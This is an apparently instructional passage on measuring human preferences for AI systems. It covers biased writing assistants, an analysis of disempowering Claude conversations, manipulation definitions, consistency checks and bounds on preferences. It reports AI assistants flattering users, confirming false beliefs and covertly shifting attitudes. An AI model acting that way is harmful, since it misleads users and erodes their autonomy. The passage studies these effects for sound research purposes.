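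The researchers also looked for a behavioral sign of attachment by letting people spend extra time saying goodbye to the model. After four weeks, 44% did so, twice the odds for people who had had a single conversation. Kirk and colleagues did not assign people to the two trials at random, so this difference could have other causes. Averaged over all the versions, people were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to the relationship-seeking models than to the relationship-avoiding ones.

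### Biased writing suggestions

A system can also change people's opinions while they use it for something else. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Some wrote unaided, while others used an assistant that the researchers had set up to suggest text favoring one side. If someone began with "In my view", the assistant might complete the sentence with an argument that the death penalty violates the Constitution.

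Afterwards, everyone rated their own position on a five-point scale. *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* (Science News, 2026) reports that people who had used the assistant were almost half a point closer to its position than people who had not. Even people who had accepted none of its suggestions shifted towards its position. Yet about three-quarters of those with an assistant called the suggestions reasonable and balanced.

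The suggestions had a larger effect when they appeared in the writing assistant than when people read them as ordinary text, partly because the assistant led people to include its arguments in their own essays. The same suggestions can affect both a person's writing and their survey answers, so anyone who treats these as separate signals could mistake their agreement for a settled conviction.

The researchers warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others afterwards, and neither warning reduced its effect. A disclaimer on the screen is therefore not enough to make someone's later answers independent of the system. Asking people whether an assistant influenced them isn't a reliable check either, since most participants did not notice that it had.

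The experiments measured attitudes shortly after the writing task, so they do not show how long the change lasts. But even a brief change matters if a developer collects feedback during or just after a conversation.

### Approval of potentially disempowering conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, from one week in December 2025, for harmful influence. They defined a conversation as having *disempowerment potential* if it could lead a user to believe something false, adopt value judgments that are not their own, or act against their values. For example, the assistant might confirm a user's belief that relatives are spying on them, or write a breakup message that the user sends unchanged. A Claude model classified the conversations, and over 95% of its ratings fell within one severity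 level of a human's.

Severe potential for false beliefs, the most common severe form, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). The risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

To see how users rated such exchanges, Sharma and colleagues examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was also above average where users seemed to have actually adopted a false belief, but well below average where they seemed to have made judgments or taken actions that conflicted with their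 values.

This last contrast is partly a result of the method. The classifier often recognized such judgments and actions by the user's regret, and people who express regret are unlikely to click thumbs-up. Someone who has adopted a false belief usually has no reason to complain. A developer who relies on these clicks will therefore learn mainly about the harms that users notice.

Several explanations other than harmful influence could account for the high approval:

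- People may really want to hand over some decisions. Sharma and colleagues note that the ratings could reflect a robust human desire to defer.
- People who click the buttons may differ from those who don't.
- A rating applies to a whole conversation, so a user may approve of it for reasons unrelated to the part that the classifier flagged.
- Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

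The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential also rose over the year. It rose within high-risk topics too, so a shift toward those topics can't explain the whole increase. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to any one cause. The kinds of people who give feedback may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

They also tested whether a reward model would encourage disempowering responses. They wrote 360 prompts that invited such responses, generated 32 responses to each, and used one of Anthropic's standard reward models to pick the best. Picking by its scores did not substantially change the share of disempowering responses, so the reward model did not favor them, as users appeared to, but did not discourage them either.

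In the conversations with potential for false beliefs, the most common pattern was a loop in which the user asked for confirmation, the assistant gave it, and the user built a larger claim on it. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) concludes more generally that a user's next request may partly reflect the assistant's earlier replies. Ten requests for reassurance in one conversation are therefore not ten independent pieces of evidence that the user wants it.

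### Preferences recorded before exposure

The simplest check is to ask people what they want before they use the system. Before her first conversation, Maria could write down how an assistant should respond if her plan has a serious flaw, and rate a fixed set of answers that includes A and B. Three months later, she could rate the same set again. Different ratings would show that her preferences had changed, but not why. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers who studied the writing suggestions, told Science News about taking a similar precaution by writing down any ideas before asking AI for help.

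*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024) describes an experiment that tested whether a biased AI system influences people's judgments. Participants first completed 150 trials on their own, judging whether groups of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad. They then made 300 more judgments and saw the AI's response after each one. They changed their answer in 32.7% of the trials in which the AI disagreed with them, but in only 0.3% of those in which it agreed. Interacting with the AI increased their bias.

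In the unaided trials, participants had a small bias at first, which disappeared with practice before they saw any AI response. An analyst who only compares judgments before and after exposure to the system may therefore credit or blame it for a change that would have happened anyway.

Old preferences can also be a poor guide. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models what happens when assistants hold people to their past values. In each period, an assistant moves its estimate of the user's values a fraction λ of the way toward the user's current values. Its advice pulls the user a fraction α of the way back toward that estimate, while experience pulls the user a fraction w of the way toward the values that suit present circumstances.

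If circumstances change at a steady speed v, and we leave out chance and the influence of other people, the user ends up trailing behind them by

v × (1 + α/λ) / w

Without an assistant, α is zero and the lag is v/w. If α is twice λ, the lag is three times as long. This is a model, not a measurement, but it shows why a developer should treat recorded preferences as evidence of where a person started, not as permanent instructions.

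### Users who have never been exposed

To separate the system's influence from other changes, the analyst needs a comparison group of people who do not use the system. An experiment on X shows why they should also never have used it. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to a feed ranked by X's algorithm or to a chronological one for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Before the experiment, 76% of them had been using the algorithmic feed.

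Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed moved views on policies and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Among people already using the algorithmic feed, switching it off had no comparable effect. This second group was larger, so a lack of data does not explain the difference. An analyst who had tested only the second group would have concluded that the algorithm did not influence political views.

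Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason for the asymmetry. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following them after it was turned off. Differences between the two groups might also explain some of the asymmetry, since people had chosen their original feeds themselves. Either way, taking a system away from existing users for a few weeks does not restore the preferences they had before using it.

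A developer could avoid this problem by delaying access for a random share of new users. The table below shows invented results for people like Maria, who rate the same answers before the study and again two months later. Each entry is the average rating of flattering answers minus the average rating of candid ones.

| Group | Before | After two months | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering assistant | −0.5 | +0.7 | +1.2 |
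| Plain-spoken assistant | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| No assistant yet | −0.5 | −0.1 | +0.4 |

People without an assistant also moved toward flattery, perhaps because they had grown attached to their plans. Subtracting their change leaves 0.8 points as the effect of the flattering assistant. The analyst can do the same subtraction for the other signals.

Unexposed users are becoming hard to find. A third of the participants in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues had already used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year. People waiting for one assistant can also use another, which makes the measured effect smaller than the true one. The analyst should at least ask what else participants have been using, and keep the comparison group waiting long enough for slow changes to appear.

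### Baselines and limits on change

In the table, the flattering assistant moved people 0.8 points compared with no assistant and 1.5 points compared with the plain-spoken one. Every measure of influence needs a *baseline policy*, a description of what would have happened otherwise. Having no assistant is a natural baseline for deciding whether to release one at all, but the current version is more useful for choosing between two versions.

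Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a limit on influence relative to a baseline. Let π be the system's way of acting, π₀ the baseline, and Δ(t) the distance between the average preferences that π and π₀ would produce at time t. Their *bounded influence* constraint has two parts:

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

Δ(t) ≤ δ for every t

Here B is a budget for total influence over the time span, and δ caps the influence at each moment. In the news example, gossip raises the user's value for gossip by 3 in each of the last nine periods, for a total of 27. Either a budget of 12 or a cap of 2 would rule out the plan.

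The formulas have gaps. Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit how fast preferences change, but it limits how far they are from the baseline at any moment, so a system could use up the full allowance in one step. The budget also depends on the time span, because a small permanent change keeps adding to the total. And because the distance compares averages, opposite changes can cancel out. If a developer applied the limit to a whole population, a system could pass even if it made half the users more extreme in one direction and half in the other.

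The constraint is incomplete because Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure the distance, where to set the limits and which baseline to use. They suggest that an educational system might need a human tutor as its baseline. The analyst also has to estimate Δ from signals that the other four causes can distort, although comparison with an unexposed group removes any distortion that affects both groups equally.

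Carroll and colleagues suggest a different limit, which allows unlimited change as long as all the person's possible selves approve. They call a way of acting *unambiguously desirable* if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. Suppose that without the app, the user would read ordinary news worth 60 over the ten periods. Gossip fails the test because it is worth only 50 under the original preferences. A series of documentaries worth 7 a period under both sets of preferences would pass, with a total of 70. But when a person's possible selves disagree strongly, doing nothing may be the only option that passes.

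### Telling manipulation from learning

Limits on change treat all influence alike, but some influence is welcome. If the ten-period example used jazz instead of gossip, with the same numbers, a user who valued jazz at 5 and grew to love it would seem to have gained something, even though the original preferences still rate ten periods of jazz below ten of news. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own examples, where changing the story but not the mathematics can make objectionable influence desirable. The criterion for separating manipulation from learning therefore has to come from outside the model.

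Concealment is one possible criterion for manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a person's beliefs, emotions or decisions toward an objective hidden from that person. An assistant would meet this definition if it recommended a product because the maker had paid for the recommendation and didn't tell the user. A tutor with an open lesson plan would not. The definition doesn't fit every case, though. A model that learned to flatter because annotators rewarded flattery may have no hidden objective in the ordinary sense. Disclosure also doesn't make influence harmless, since the warnings about biased writing suggestions did not reduce the suggestions' effect.

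Kanwal and Tran propose accuracy as another standard, under which a system should not, on average, increase the factual errors on which a person's preferences depend. In earlier research, they found that students' preferences about education could rest on mistaken theories of learning, and changed when someone corrected the mistakes. By this standard, Maria is learning if she comes to prefer candid answers because she has found out how often cafés fail, but not if she comes to prefer praise because the assistant has convinced her that her plan has no weaknesses. An analyst can test her on the facts before and after. But the standard doesn't cover a taste for gossip that involves no false belief.

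A third approach is to ask people afterwards whether they are glad they changed. Kanwal and Tran include such a requirement, judging the whole course of events by the person's final preferences. This can catch influence that people come to regret, such as messages they wish they had not sent. But it is least reliable when the influence was most thorough. The gossip reader will approve of the gossip, and in the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, most people who had acted on a false belief said they still believed it and expressed no regret.

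Asking people beforehand how they would like to change avoids that problem. Before using the app, someone may say that they would like to learn to enjoy jazz and would hate to become a gossip reader. Their answer distinguishes two changes that produce identical numbers. Maria might say that she hopes to get better at taking criticism and doesn't want to depend on praise. The analyst could then judge the assistant by whether it moved her in the direction she chose. Her answer is still a stated preference, so framing and the wish to sound sensible can influence it, and she has to give it before she knows what the change would be like.

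## Testing for a shared distortion by experiment

In the experiments on wording, wishes, audiences, attention and exposure to an AI system, researchers introduced a suspected cause for some people but not others, then compared the two groups. Most of these experiments recorded only one or two signals. To test whether a cause distorts several signals together, an analyst has to record all of the signals in both groups.

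### A general procedure

1. List the signals that the estimate will use.
2. List the suspected causes and mark which signals each one could reach, by tracing how it might affect the person before or during each response.
3. Find a way to switch one cause on and off without changing anything else, and assign people to the two conditions at random.
4. Record every signal in both conditions.
5. Compare how far each signal shifts.

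The following table applies the first three steps to Maria's two answers.

| Suspected cause | On | Off | Signals it could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | Answer A as written | Neutral text replaces the praise | All four |
| Screen position | A above B | B above A | Choices, and ratings on the same screen |
| An onlooker | Partner in the room | Alone | All four, since people can also fake a smile |
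| Overlooked warning | Warning in its usual place | Warning highlighted | All four |

The neutral text should be about as long as the praise, because simply cutting the praise would also make answer A shorter.

Suppose the analyst tests the praise on 800 people who are planning a café, 400 per condition. The following table shows invented results. Each entry is the average lead of answer A over answer B, in standard deviations, so a negative number favors B. With the praise in place, all four signals favor A. The last three columns show what might happen when neutral text replaces the praise.

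| Signal | With praise | Without praise, if it affected all signals | Without praise, if it affected only ratings | Without praise, if it affected no signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Stated preference | 0.45 | −0.05 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Rating | 0.55 | −0.15 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| Emotional reaction | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.42 |

If all the signals shift, their original agreement came from the praise. The shifts range from 0.40 for emotional reactions to 0.70 for ratings, and their relative sizes estimate the relative loadings in the measurement model. If only the ratings shift, the distortion is specific to them. The other signals still favor A, so people seem to like something about it besides the praise, and the analyst can correct the ratings or leave them out.

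If no signal shifts, praise probably doesn't explain A's lead. But the result would look the same if people had skimmed past the praise, or if the neutral text still sounded warm. The analyst can check by asking a separate group how encouraging each version is. Like a framing test, this experiment would also miss a distortion common to both conditions.

### How many people the test needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of d standard deviations at the 5% significance level, the analyst needs

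n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people in each condition. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. For a shift of 0.2, n is about 392, or 784 people in total. Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many.

Testing four signals makes the patterns harder to interpret. If praise shifts all four by 0.2 and their errors are independent, the chance that all four results are significant is only 0.8⁴, or 41%. An analyst who only counted significant results would therefore often mistake a shared distortion for a partial one. If praise has no effect, the chance of at least one false alarm is 19%. A stricter significance level of 1.25% for each signal lowers this to about 5%, but raises the required sample to about 558 people per condition.

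A significant shift in ratings and a nonsignificant shift in choices may not differ significantly from each other, so the analyst should compare the sizes of the shifts and their margins of error. Detecting a difference of 0.2 between two shifts takes about 392 people per condition if the same people provide both signals and their responses correlate at 0.5. If separate groups provide the signals, it takes 784 people per group.

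### Testing several causes together

Testing one cause at a time can also mislead. Suppose praise mainly sways people who have missed the warning about the rent. Praise shifts ratings by 0.7 standard deviations when the warning is in its usual place, but by only 0.1 when the warning is highlighted. An analyst who tested praise only with the highlighted warning would conclude that praise hardly affects ratings.

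A *crossed experiment* avoids this by randomly assigning people to every combination of the causes. Here the four combinations are praise or neutral text, each with an ordinary or a highlighted warning. Every participant contributes to both comparisons, so 784 people, 196 per combination, are enough to detect an average shift of 0.2 from either cause. Two separate experiments would need 1,568 in total. Testing whether one cause changes the effect of the other takes more people. Detecting a difference of 0.2 between the effect of praise with highlighting and its effect without highlighting takes about 3,136.

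Cernat and Oberski (2022), in *Estimating stochastic survey response errors using the multitrait-multierror model*, applied this idea to six questions about immigration in a British household survey. They varied three features of the questions:

- whether a statement said that the country should allow "more" or "fewer" immigrants, to measure social desirability
- whether the answer scale started with "agree" or "disagree", to measure people's tendency to agree with any statement
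- whether the scale had 2 points or 11

Together, these make eight versions of each question. Answering all eight would have tired people and let their earlier answers influence later ones, so each person answered two, one at the start of the survey and one at the end, in random order.

The order of the answer scale changed average responses by 0.25 standard deviations, and the direction of the statement changed them by 0.18. The number of scale points was one of the largest sources of error. It also affected the size of the social desirability effect, and a researcher who tested social desirability on only one scale would have missed that.

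Random assignment shows that these features changed the answers, but the explanations for why they did are interpretations. For example, switching "more" to "fewer" might change people's answers for reasons other than wanting to look good. Cernat and Oberski studied only stated opinions, so their results don't show whether the same causes would affect choices or emotional reactions.

### Identical items presented differently

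An *identical-pair check* takes two items that cannot differ in value and presents them differently. Their true values cancel out, so any consistent gap in how people judge them measures distortion. In a classic example, Nisbett and Wilson found that shoppers favored the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings. They discovered this by accident, while trying and failing to influence shoppers with the stockings' smell. When asked directly whether position could have affected their choice, virtually all of the 52 shoppers denied it.

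In another of their experiments, a single cause distorted several judgments. Students watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. Half saw a version in which he was warm, and half saw one in which he was cold. Most who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. His mannerisms may really have differed a little between the two recordings, but his face and accent presumably did not. Someone who saw only the ratings from the cold version could have mistaken them for three separate reasons to dislike him. The students made the same mistake, saying that his accent, looks and mannerisms had lowered their opinion of him.

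An analyst could show people the same assessment of Maria's café twice, once under the name of a famous AI model and once under an unknown name. If the name has no effect, people should choose each version half the time. About 194 people are enough for an 80% chance of detecting a 60–40 split. To test the effect of praise, the analyst could put a compliment before the assessment for one group and a neutral greeting for another, then ask both groups how accurate the assessment itself is.

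People may notice that two texts are identical and give them the same score to be consistent. Separating the texts with other items, or showing them to different groups, reduces this risk. Like other comparisons of two versions, this check can't detect distortions that affect both equally. It also can't show which presentation distorted the ratings, which is why the wine experiment needed a blind tasting.

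### Finding a signal that the cause cannot reach

When a cause distorts all the available signals, the analyst needs a new signal that the cause cannot affect. Using a different kind of measurement is not enough by itself. Suppose the analyst adds a camera that measures Maria's smile and a wristband that measures her pulse. If praise changes how she feels while she reads, both devices will record the effect, even though they can avoid errors that arise when people fill in questionnaires.

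Podsakoff and colleagues encourage researchers to use sources other than questionnaires, such as wearable sensors, but warn that sensors have errors of their own. The evidence they review on changing the format of questions is mixed. The relationship between helpful behavior at work and performance evaluations was 39% stronger in studies that measured both on scales with the same number of points than in studies that used different numbers. But the same research did not find that relationships were stronger when both measures used the same type of scale, such as agreement or frequency. A new format can reduce errors that come from the old format, but it won't make Maria any less flattered.

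Asking someone else to rate a person doesn't always remove the distortion either. Podsakoff and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which how desirable a trait sounded affected people's ratings of their own personality and their peers' ratings of them equally.

A better candidate is a judgment that people make before the cause can affect it. Before she sees either answer, Maria could list what a useful assessment should cover and rank the items by importance. An outside reader could then check both answers against her list, with the praise hidden. Praise in answer A can't change a list she has already written, but her wish to sound sensible can still affect what she puts on it. A signal that one cause can't affect may therefore still be distorted by another. When the suspected cause is the learning system's influence on its users, judgments from people who have never used it serve a similar purpose.

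The new signal should stay the same when the analyst switches the suspected cause on and off, and it should change when the options really differ in value. The second requirement matters because a coin toss would meet the first. To check this, the analyst could include a third answer that gets the café's costs badly wrong and see whether the new signal ranks it last.

### Why consistent people can still be wrong

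Developers can also check whether people agree with themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues propose four kinds of consistency check.

| Check | What the analyst compares | What inconsistency suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Judgments of the same item at different times | The person has no real opinion |
| Framing | Judgments of equivalent items in different words | The person constructed a judgment on the spot |
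| Order | Judgments of the same pair in opposite orders | The person took a shortcut, such as picking the first option |
| Cross-item | Judgments of different items that involve the same value | The person has no coherent position |

Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in the PRISM dataset in which someone gave identical text scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers attributed 25 of the cases to people having no real opinion and 14 to judgments made on the spot, though these labels are their own interpretations.

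Ghafouri and colleagues then examined how inconsistency affects overall verdicts in the harmfulness ratings they had used to test wording (*PluriHarms*; Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026). All 100 annotators rated the same 150 requests, but nobody rated a request twice, so the researchers measured consistency indirectly. They grouped the requests by theme, such as child harm or privacy, and compared the spread of each person's ratings within a theme with the spread in random sets of that person's ratings. A ratio close to 1 between the two spreads means the person's ratings were no more alike within themes than across them.

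The more consistent half of the annotators rated requests 13.19 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half. The less consistent annotators were also more lenient, so their inconsistency was not just noise that averaging would remove. If the halves are equal in size, dropping the less consistent one raises the overall average by about 6.6 points, half the gap between them.

Ghafouri and colleagues also simulated panels of five annotators, counting a request as harmful if a majority rated it above 50. In their main text, they report that 18.6% of verdicts flipped after filtering. In their appendix, however, 17 of 150 verdicts (about 11%) flipped when the panels contained only the more consistent annotators, and 11 flipped when they contained only the less consistent ones. Together these make 28 of 150, close to 18.6%, so the main figure may combine the two. Flips are also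 unusually likely in this dataset because Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline requests.

The flips don't show that the consistent annotators were right. Requests within a theme can vary widely in how harmful they are, so an annotator who gives 90 to everything involving children can look more consistent than one who distinguishes a worried parent's question from a predator's. This could explain part of the link between consistency and severity. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering annotators improves the resulting reward model.

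They also ran a small survey on wording, in which 15 people rated two pairs of equivalent requests. The average ratings within a pair differed by 17.7 points, and the difference was statistically significant for one pair. Only two people gave at least one pair ratings 15 or more points apart. It is hard to see how the averages could differ so much when so few people's ratings did, and the sample is too small to settle the question.

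The main weakness of consistency checks is that a shared distortion can pass all of them. Suppose Maria gives answer A a 9 and answer B a 6 because A contains praise. She gives the same scores a week later, after the analyst rewords the answers, and after the answers swap places on the screen. She also prefers praise in answers about other subjects. Comparing her repeated ratings reveals random error but not her bias toward praise, which is the same each time. A stable bias can even make her look more reliable, because it adds to what her repeated ratings have in common.

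Some biases do seem to be this stable. *Estimating Measurement Error in Longitudinal Data Using the Longitudinal MultiTrait MultiError Approach* analyzed answers to the British survey questions over three waves. Errors from social desirability were very stable over time, unlike errors from the answer scale. Asking the same question again would therefore miss much of the social desirability bias.

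Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every check while answering a different question from the one the developer intended. For such cases they recommend interviewing annotators and testing whether an item works differently for different groups. They also suggest giving more weight to consistent annotators when training a reward model, which would increase the influence of anyone with a stable bias.

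Even so, the checks help find careless or arbitrary answers, and they are cheap. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

### Statistical remedies after data collection

Researchers who can't run another experiment often look for shared error in the data they already have. Podsakoff, MacKenzie and colleagues (2003) reviewed its causes in *Common Method Biases in Behavioral Research*. One is people's wish to appear consistent, which can create a relationship between answers that would otherwise be unrelated. In their 2024 review, Podsakoff and colleagues found serious limitations in all four popular statistical remedies they assessed.

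The *single-factor test* checks whether one factor explains more than half of the variation. This threshold is arbitrary, and smaller shared errors can still bias the results. The test makes even less sense for several signals of one preference, because accurate signals would also share a dominant factor, the preference itself.

A second remedy adds an *unmeasured factor* to the statistical model to absorb whatever all the measurements share, which can include part of the real preference. In one simulation that the review cites, the technique was right only about 41% of the time about whether shared method error was present.

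A *marker variable* is a question unrelated to the subject but similar in form to the other questions, such as how much Maria likes the color blue. If her answer correlates with her other ratings, the researcher attributes the correlation to her general way of using rating scales and subtracts it. But praise in answer A shouldn't change how much she likes blue, so the marker can't detect the praise's effect.

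Podsakoff and colleagues are most positive about measuring a suspected cause directly, for example with a questionnaire on how strongly people seek approval, and including that measure in the analysis. This works only for causes that the researcher has identified and can measure well. Adjusting for the cause can also remove part of a real preference, since people who seek approval may really prefer an encouraging assistant.

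All of these methods work with correlations, which cannot separate a strong preference from a shared distortion. Switching a cause on and off at random adds information the original data don't contain. Podsakoff and colleagues likewise advise researchers to address shared error mainly through study design and to use statistical corrections only for a specific cause they can measure.

### Limits of experiments

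Analysts can test only the causes they think of, and even experts may not guess the right ones. Nisbett and Wilson admit that most of the influences they expected to matter in their studies had no effect, while many they expected to be irrelevant had one. Their participants were no better at guessing. Crossed experiments make it practical to include a few unlikely candidates, but they can't cover every possibility.

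An analyst cannot switch off some causes, such as Maria's pride, her upbringing or the years she has already spent with AI assistants, but can sometimes vary their strength. If two, four and eight more weeks with a flattering assistant shift people's ratings by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 standard deviations, the analyst can extend a straight line back to estimate how people would rate the answers with no exposure. But if most of the change happened in the first few days of use, long before the study began, the line will greatly underestimate the effect of exposure.

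Experiments can also introduce distortions. For example, several signals can agree because they all came from the same person. In a study that Podsakoff and colleagues cite, survey items with related meanings correlated at 0.62 when next to each other, but at only 0.35 when at least six items apart. Delays between measurements can help, but one hour seems to be too short, and people's real preferences may change over several weeks. Anonymity may have the side effect of making people less careful and less accurate.

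Some manipulations change the preference the analyst wants to measure. Wu cites experiments in which researchers secretly swapped people's choices between faces, and the swaps affected which faces those people later chose. In another experiment, researchers secretly reversed people's answers to political questions, which shifted their voting intentions. An analyst who uses this kind of deception should not treat the participants' later responses as undistorted. It is safer to estimate preferences from people who did not take part.

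## Correcting the estimate, bounding it or declining to estimate

An experiment can show that people's signals depend on a condition, but not which condition reveals their preferences. Suppose a developer offers new users two styles of assistant. Style A is encouraging, like Maria's answer A, and style B is candid, like answer B. The sign-up page preselects one style at random, and users can switch with one click. When the page preselects A, 70% of users choose A. When it preselects B, only 40% do. The preselection affects choices, but the developer still doesn't know how many users prefer A.

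The developer could choose one set of conditions as the reference and correct the estimate to match it, report a range that covers several sets of conditions, or decline to estimate and let users decide for themselves.

### Candidates for a reference condition

Five conditions are common candidates. Each removes one kind of error, but can mislead in another way.

| Condition | Main error it removes | How it can mislead |
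|---|---|---|
| Informed | False beliefs and overlooked facts | The analyst decides which facts are relevant |
| Unhurried | Careless reading | People may use the extra time to justify a first reaction |
| Unobserved | The wish to impress others | An audience may be present when the person really decides |
| Before exposure | The learning system's influence | The person doesn't yet know what using the system is like |
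| On reflection | Impulses and passing moods | People may underrate needs that they feel only in the moment |

Choosing the conditions under which to ask people for their preferences requires a normative assumption, and answers given under different conditions can conflict. Suppose Maria says before she first uses an assistant that she wants style B. Six months later, having tried both styles, she wants style A, because style B's candid answers discouraged her so much that she stopped asking questions. Her first answer is free of the assistant's influence, while her second is better informed. No condition has both advantages, because she can find out what an assistant is like only by using one.

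Conflicts also arise between choices made in advance and choices made in the moment. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. They were more likely to choose an unhealthy snack in the late afternoon, when most people are hungry, than after lunch. Hunger today is a poor reason for choosing next week's snack, but that doesn't show whether an apple or a chocolate bar is the right choice.

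Asking people which of their choices to trust does not settle which ones reflect their preferences. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, consider someone who prefers one option in advance and the other when the time comes. Some would trust the earlier choice because temptation has not yet affected it, while others would trust the later one because people fully appreciate a reward only when it is in front of them. If an analyst asks the person ahead of time which choice should count, the answer is another choice made in advance, so it can't neutrally decide whether such choices are better.

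### Keeping only the comparisons that survive

Bernheim and Rangel propose a method that can use several conditions instead of a single reference condition. The analyst lists every condition that might reveal what the person wants and excludes any there is good reason to distrust. One option is *unambiguously chosen* over another if, under all the remaining conditions, the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Where choices conflict, the analyst leaves the comparison open.

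Suppose the developer adds a style C, which gives generic business advice, and that Maria always chooses her highest-ranked style from those on offer.

| Condition | Maria's ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Before first use | B, A, C |
| After six months, unhurried | A, B, C |
| After six months, in a hurry | A, C, B |

The only comparison that holds under all three conditions is that A beats C. If the developer learns that Maria hadn't read the description of B when she was in a hurry, the developer can discard that condition, and B also beats C under the other two. The developer can rule out C but still can't say whether A or B serves her better.

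These comparisons can never run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. When all three styles are available, Maria has to choose one, and neither of the others can be unambiguously better than the one she picks. So at least one option is always unbeaten. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that among all rules that never overrule an admissible choice, theirs leaves the fewest options unbeaten.

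Admitting more conditions can only reduce the number of comparisons that survive, so much depends on which conditions the analyst excludes. Bernheim and Rangel would exclude choices that people made while misperceiving their options. In their example, someone chooses one option after hearing both described, but chooses the other when part of the description is in writing. If the room was too dark to read in, the first choice is the better guide. A simple test of what the person knew, or the person's own statement that they misunderstood, is often enough to identify such cases.

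They are more cautious about trusting the choice a person makes most often, because analysts can count conditions in many ways and people may decide best under a rare one. For example, someone may understand a contract only the one time a lawyer explains it.

For amounts of money, the method produces a range. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016), Bernheim gives the example of a person who would accept between $3 and $5 for an object, depending on how the question is framed. If the analyst has no reason to distrust any of the frames, they conclude that the object is worth between $3 and $5 to that person. Like the bounds on experimenter demand, this range depends on the assumptions behind it.

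### Bounds on what a population prefers

Bernheim and Rangel's method requires knowing what each person would choose under every condition, but a developer usually sees each user sign up only once. Goldin and Reck's *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (2018) shows how much an analyst can still learn about a group's preferences.

If the preselection in the sign-up experiment either pulls a user towards the preselected style or has no effect, then anyone who chooses A when the page preselects B would also choose A when it preselects A. Likewise, the 30% who choose B when the page preselects A would choose B either way. The users therefore fall into three groups.

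| Group | Choice when the page preselects A | Choice when the page preselects B | Share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose A | A | A | 40% |
| Always choose B | B | B | 30% |
| Swayed by the page | A | B | 30% |

Among the 70% who choose consistently, A's share is 40/70, or 57%. The swayed users' choices contain no information about what they prefer, so the share of the whole population that prefers A could be anywhere from 40%, if they all prefer B, to 70%, if they all prefer A. Averaging the two bounds to get 55% would assume, without evidence, that exactly half of the swayed users prefer A.

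The method depends on four assumptions:

- The preselection doesn't change which style a user really prefers.
- The developer assigns users to the two pages at random.
- Users who would choose the same style on both pages really prefer it.
- Nobody reacts against the page by choosing a style only when the page preselects the other one.

The last assumption could fail if some users distrust whatever a company preselects and choose the other option. Let x be the share of users who do this. They choose A when the page preselects B, so they are among the 40%, and they choose B when the page preselects A, so they are also among the 30%. That leaves 40% − x of users who always choose A and 30% − x who always choose B. The largest possible x is 30%, which would leave 10% who always choose A and nobody who always chooses B. The preferences of the other 90% are unknown, so A's true share could be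 anywhere from 10% to 100%. Among consistent users, A's share would still be at least 57%, because subtracting the same number from both groups increases the larger group's proportion.

Goldin and Reck applied the method to a large American company that changed the default for its pension plan in 1998. When new employees had to sign up, 49.1% joined the plan, and when the company enrolled them automatically, 85.9% stayed in. Assuming nobody reacted against the default, 63.2% of employees would have made the same choice under either default, and 77.7% of those preferred to be in the plan. Automatic enrollment raised participation in every group of employees that Goldin and Reck could distinguish. This supports the assumption but doesn't prove it, since a few people in each group could have reacted against the default. Without the assumption, the data show only that at least 35% of all employees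 preferred to be in the plan.

To get a single figure for the whole workforce, Goldin and Reck had to make further assumptions about the employees swayed by the default:

- If they have the same preferences as consistent employees, 77.7% of the workforce prefers the plan.
- If they have the same preferences as consistent employees of similar pay, age, sex and race, the figure is 75.0%.
- If people follow the default mainly when they have little to gain from switching, it is 69.2% in a model that Goldin and Reck estimated.

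All three figures fall between 49.1% and 85.9%, and the choices alone don't show which is right. The first is the least plausible, because groups with more consistent employees preferred the plan more strongly.

### A second distortion in both conditions

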